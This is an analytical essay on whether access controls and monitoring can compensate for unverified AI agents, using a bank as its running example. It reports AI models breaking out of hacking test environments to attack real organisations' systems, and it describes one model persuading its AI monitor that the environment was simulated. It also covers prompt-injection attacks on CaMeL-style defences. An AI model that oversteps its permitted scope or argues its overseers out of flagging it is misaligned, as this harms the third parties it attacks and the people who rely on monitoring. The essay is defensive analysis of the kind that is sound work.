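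How many failures occur before the bank catches one depends on how much it checks. If it examines a random 1 percent of the model's decisions and recognises every failure it sees, each failure has a 1 in 100 chance of being caught, so on average the first one caught is the hundredth. This average is the same however rare failures are, though the hundredth takes longer to arrive when they are rare. If the bank recognises only half the failures it examines, the average doubles to 200. Checking every decision would catch the first failure, but only a check that runs before the decision takes effect can prevent the harm.

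Whether 100 failures are acceptable depends on the harm. The bank can apologise to 100 wrongly refused applicants and offer them loans, but it may never recover 100 payments to a thief. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, one failure might be too many. Continuous checking is therefore a good substitute for strong evidence before release only where each failure is small and reversible. Otherwise, the evidence has to come first, or the model must be unable to do the damage.

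Running a check more often also doesn't improve it. If the bank has no test for whether it treats applicants with dignity, running its other tests every hour won't fill that gap. And a customer who used Snoogle's backdoor looks like any other approved applicant on the day of the decision. She may default a year later, but so will many honest borrowers, and the bank's monitoring would record her loan as just another default.

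## Whether checks on access can make up for an unverified model

A bank that can't verify how a model will behave can still limit what the model can do. Zero trust for AI assumes that if a gateway checks every action and keeps its effects small, nobody has to understand why the model chose it. This assumption held in the invoice example, where fixed rules stopped the payment even though the agent had followed the attacker's instructions.

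### What carries over from networks

Identity, permission and containment work for an agent much as they do for an employee with a laptop. Checking whether a signature matches the register, or whether a token includes permission to change a supplier's record, gives a yes-or-no answer. A sandbox with no route to the internet contains a program whether the program is sound, faulty or malicious.

These checks also let the bank cap its losses without knowing anything about the model. Suppose the payment agent can pay only accounts on file, at most €10,000 at a time and 200 times a day. The most it could pay out in a day is €2 million, all to real suppliers, who would probably return most of it. If the bank normally pays out €150,000 a day, it could add a daily limit of €200,000 and cut the worst case by 90%. Testing the model can't produce a cap like this, because an attacker who finds a rare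 failure can reuse it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Whether the person logging in is the loan officer is a question of fact, and the bank can usually answer it. Suppose a customer asks the bank's agent whether to combine her debts into one longer loan. The gateway can confirm that the agent may read her accounts and reply to her, but not that its advice is sound. That depends on how secure her job is and how much she minds paying for longer, and two honest advisers could disagree about it.

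An agent can also do harm within its permissions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, where an agent that has read a planted instruction can still leak data by putting it in a plausible message.

Employees can misuse valid access too, and zero trust networks don't prevent that. But the bank has other reasons to expect a loan officer to behave well. It interviewed and trained her, and she knows it can dismiss her or take her to court. None of this applies to an agent in the same way, so the bank has to rely much more on the access checks.

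### Keeping instructions apart from data

The best evidence for the bet comes from defences that separate a user's instructions from the material an agent reads. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor, explains that CaMeL splits the agent's work between two language models. For an invoice, it would go like this:

1. The first model sees only the clerk's request, "pay supplier 318's invoice if it matches the order", and writes a short program for the whole job.
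2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it needs the total, it hands the invoice to the second model, which has no tools.
3. The second model returns a value, such as €4,800. The software stores it with a label recording where it came from, and the first model never reads the invoice.
4. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with the bank's policies. One policy might forbid payments to any account number taken from an invoice.

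A planted instruction can corrupt a value, such as the invoice total, but can't add a step to the program.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found a gap in CaMeL when one agent delegates work to others. In a database of job applicants, they planted an instruction to email the data to an outsider. They then asked three agents, all using CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The first two agents kept to their programs. But the summary carried the planted text to the third agent, which treated everything it received as its user's instructions and emailed the data to the outsider. The researchers therefore built multi-CaMeL, in which agents pass instructions and data to each other through separate channels.

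They then ran 949 attacks on each of five models under each arrangement. The table shows how many succeeded.

| Model | No protection | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

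The zeros in the last column are more convincing than GPT-5.5's zero without protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5 may have faced weak attacks, since attackers who adapted to their target beat every leading model in a large trial. Multi-CaMeL's zero results from its design, though its software can still lose track of where some values came from.

The protection makes agents less useful. Without it, the five models completed an average of 72 percent of the harmless tasks in the same benchmark, ranging from 28 to 87 percent. On a second benchmark, of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2, for a total loss of about 25 points. For the two strongest models, the loss was about 14 points.

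Most of the failures occurred because the first model has to plan before it sees any data. If an invoice refers to a credit note, an ordinary agent can open it, but a CaMeL agent can't unless its program already contains that step.

Results from other settings are less encouraging. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls, cut successful attacks on one benchmark from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. But when *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a simplified CaMeL to agents that type commands into a computer, neither clearly reduced attacks. Progent also cut the agents' usefulness by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models measured. *INFUSE* limits these conclusions to its own adaptations. Still, a good rule is probably much harder to write for a command line, which can do almost anything,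 than for a payment tool, which does one thing.

Longer jobs also give an attacker more decisions to influence. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), programs for operating a desktop computer averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branching points, compared with about five tool calls and four branching points in the benchmark that CaMeL started with. At 24 of the 40 branching points, the next step depended on a language model's answer. An attacker who can't add a step may still influence which branch the program takes.

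### When models left their tests

In summer 2026, AI companies disclosed incidents in which models broke into real organisations' systems with no attacker involved. The models were supposed to be practising hacking in closed test environments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the most detailed account, covers four cases. In each, a Claude model had to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. The model was told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

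| Case | What failed | Which check would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package | Configuration, then the model's judgement | A gateway that connects only to the practice machines |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | Configuration, unstated permissions and judgement | The same gateway |
| An internal research model entered an outsider's system | Configuration, then judgement | The same gateway |
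| An early Claude Opus 4.6 entered outsiders' systems after its own target became unreachable | Configuration of both the network and the stop command, then judgement | The same gateway, or a stop command that worked |
| Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a UK government test | Judgement, within internet access that the testers had granted | Only a check on each destination or action |
| OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment | Containment | A second barrier outside the first |
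| Google and Meta models reached real companies | Containment | A monitored gateway, if it covered the route the model took |

The first four cases support the bet that checks on access can make up for an unverified model. Anthropic believes the cases would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and a gateway would have isolated them regardless of the models' reasoning. The company first described three of the cases as closer to operational failures, but decided after a longer investigation that the models had also behaved badly.

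Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack because it could reach the company from the test network. Perimeter-based security relies on the same mistaken assumption, that a connection implies permission. None of the instructions had specified which systems were off limits. When Anthropic replayed the moment of decision, the model kept engaging with the company's system in about 69 percent of runs. Adding proof that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the figure to 23 percent, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

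Mythos 5 was harder to stop. It kept describing the internet as a simulation, although other copies of the model given the same evidence without the history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Given stronger evidence, it acknowledged possible harm but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An instruction can therefore help, but it can't replace a gateway because it depends on the model's judgement.

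The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but another configuration error had broken the command for doing so. It tried seven more times before its session ended.

The British case is the strongest evidence against betting that access checks can make up for an unverified model. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers at the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. A check on whether it could go online would have approved every connection. The OpenAI case raises a different problem, because a barrier is itself software and may have flaws. OpenAI disclosed that case on 21 July, nine days before Anthropic reported the first of its own in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

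Johnson lists Google and Meta among the companies whose models escaped but does not give the cause in either case. Security experts said the companies' test environments lacked proper technical controls and outside monitoring. Some of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. If so, the disclosed cases, which are the ones somebody found, may not be typical.

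### The US guidance

NIST, NSA and CISA issued the official American response on 16 October as voluntary guidance. The guidance calls the systems it covers "super intelligence", the government's new term, but its definitions fit the agents that companies already use. It sets out ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. Actions caused by prompt injection don't count, because an adversary instructed them. The invoice attack would therefore not be a control incident, but it would be one if an agent emptied the supplier database to finish its work faster. A gateway can refuse the request in either case, but investigators need the distinction to choose a fix. They might filter invoices to fix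 the first problem and retrain or replace the model to fix the second.

Several of the practices match what went wrong in the tests. Testers should:

- tell agents exactly what is in scope
- send any necessary internet traffic through a monitored gateway, if possible with a list of approved destinations
- use infrastructure once and then discard it
- build ways to shut an agent down quickly
- expect agents to find and exploit configuration errors frequently

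The last item is the most important, because it does not assume that a small mistake will go unnoticed. After an incident, the organisation should strengthen its containment before it restarts the agent. Johnson adds that the guidance calls for senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or resume a project.

The guidance mainly addresses organisations that train or test advanced agents, though it may also apply to those that use them, such as the bank. NSA (2026) encourages all organisations using the technology to adopt the guidance. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that it leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance asks companies to take reports from affected outsiders and coordinate with them, but it is voluntary, so a company whose systems an agent has entered can't force anyone to follow it. In November,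 NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying.

### What constant checking costs

Automatic checks cause little delay, but human ones can cause a lot. In a desktop job with 41 tool calls, software that takes a fifth of a second per check adds about eight seconds. A clerk who spends half a minute on each check adds about 20 minutes, which may cancel the benefit of automating the job.

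Sending the clerk only the suspicious requests saves time, but most of those alerts can be false. Suppose the payment agent makes 5,000 tool calls a month and a monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of them. If it also flags one real attack, 50 of the clerk's 51 alerts are false alarms, and she may well have got used to clicking "approve" by the time the real one arrives.

Stricter monitors make this worse. Anthropic found that the filters it uses to stop customers from hacking would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But the filters flagged more than 40 percent of the model's turns in each incident, including many from before the model reached the internet. They would have stopped the exercises almost at once, so the company doesn't use them in hacking tests. A bank could have the same problem with an agent that investigates fraud, because much of the agent's legitimate work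 would look suspicious.

A milder monitor, which checks each action in Anthropic's coding product, would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's. It would have denied only 7 percent of the research model's actions, perhaps because its attack looked like an ordinary exercise.

People can't do all this checking themselves. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents. A first filter left 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each of those would need about 77 working years. Johnson reports that METR's Chris Painter told Congress the industry relies on AI monitors because there is too much data for people to sift.

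But a model that checks another model can make the same mistakes. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a Claude model, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted Mythos 5's argument that the environment was simulated. When researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 percent. Adding a second monitor might not help much. If each monitor misses one attack in ten, both will miss one in 100 if their errors are independent, but still one in ten if both accept the same arguments.

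If each check needs another check, the chain has to end in something simple enough for a person to verify. A list of approved destinations is simple enough, because the gateway compares addresses without evaluating the model's reasoning. The guidance therefore warns against relying on AI alone to monitor AI, and recommends that both people and AI systems try to defeat the controls before anyone depends on them.

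### The defenders' replies

Defenders of access checks can point out that, in the multi-CaMeL experiments, the strongest models generally lost much less of their usefulness under protection than the others did. This loss may therefore shrink as models get better at planning.

The experts in Johnson (2026), *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, also dispute that agents are beyond control. They think people can test language models and largely control them with familiar security measures and policy choices. The Anthropic cases mostly support this view, since the missing measure was an ordinary one. Sabin (2026), in *Forget the sandbox*, reports that the industry is nevertheless looking beyond sandboxes, and quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asking for systems with "limits we can test, and actions we can always contain".

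Better models solve less of the problem than they may seem to. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of 150 runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33 percent. Anthropic advises caution about these figures because the tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly identified the environment as fake. The company also regards secure infrastructure as only one of several necessary layers of protection, and wants its models to behave well when the other layers fail. This is sensible, but it means giving up the strong claim that access checks make it unnecessary to know anything about the model.

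The weaker form is easier to defend. If the bank has configured its checks correctly and tested them, it needs to know very little about the model to allow an action with a definite limit, such as a payment or a connection to an outside computer. Banks already let clerks handle money without knowing what they are thinking.

### Harm with valid permission

Some harm involves no forbidden request. In the earlier lending experiment, the scoring model flagged 100 of the 500 people in group A who would have repaid, but only 40 of the 800 in group B. Suppose the bank had used the model and refused all 140. Each refusal would have passed every access check, because the approved program, with the approved weights, would have read only the records it needed and returned a number to an officer entitled to see it.

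Advice causes harm in a similar way. If the agent persuades a customer to take a longer loan that she can't afford, it uses only its permission to answer her. Omissions are even harder to catch, because the gateway has no request to refuse when an agent never mentions the right of appeal.

Other harm is visible only across many cases. Suppose the agent answers applicants from one district within an hour and those from another within three days. Each email is permitted and polite. The access logs would record when every email went out, so an auditor could compare the districts, but she would first need a reason to suspect a difference. Somebody at the bank would then have to decide how long a delay is unfair.
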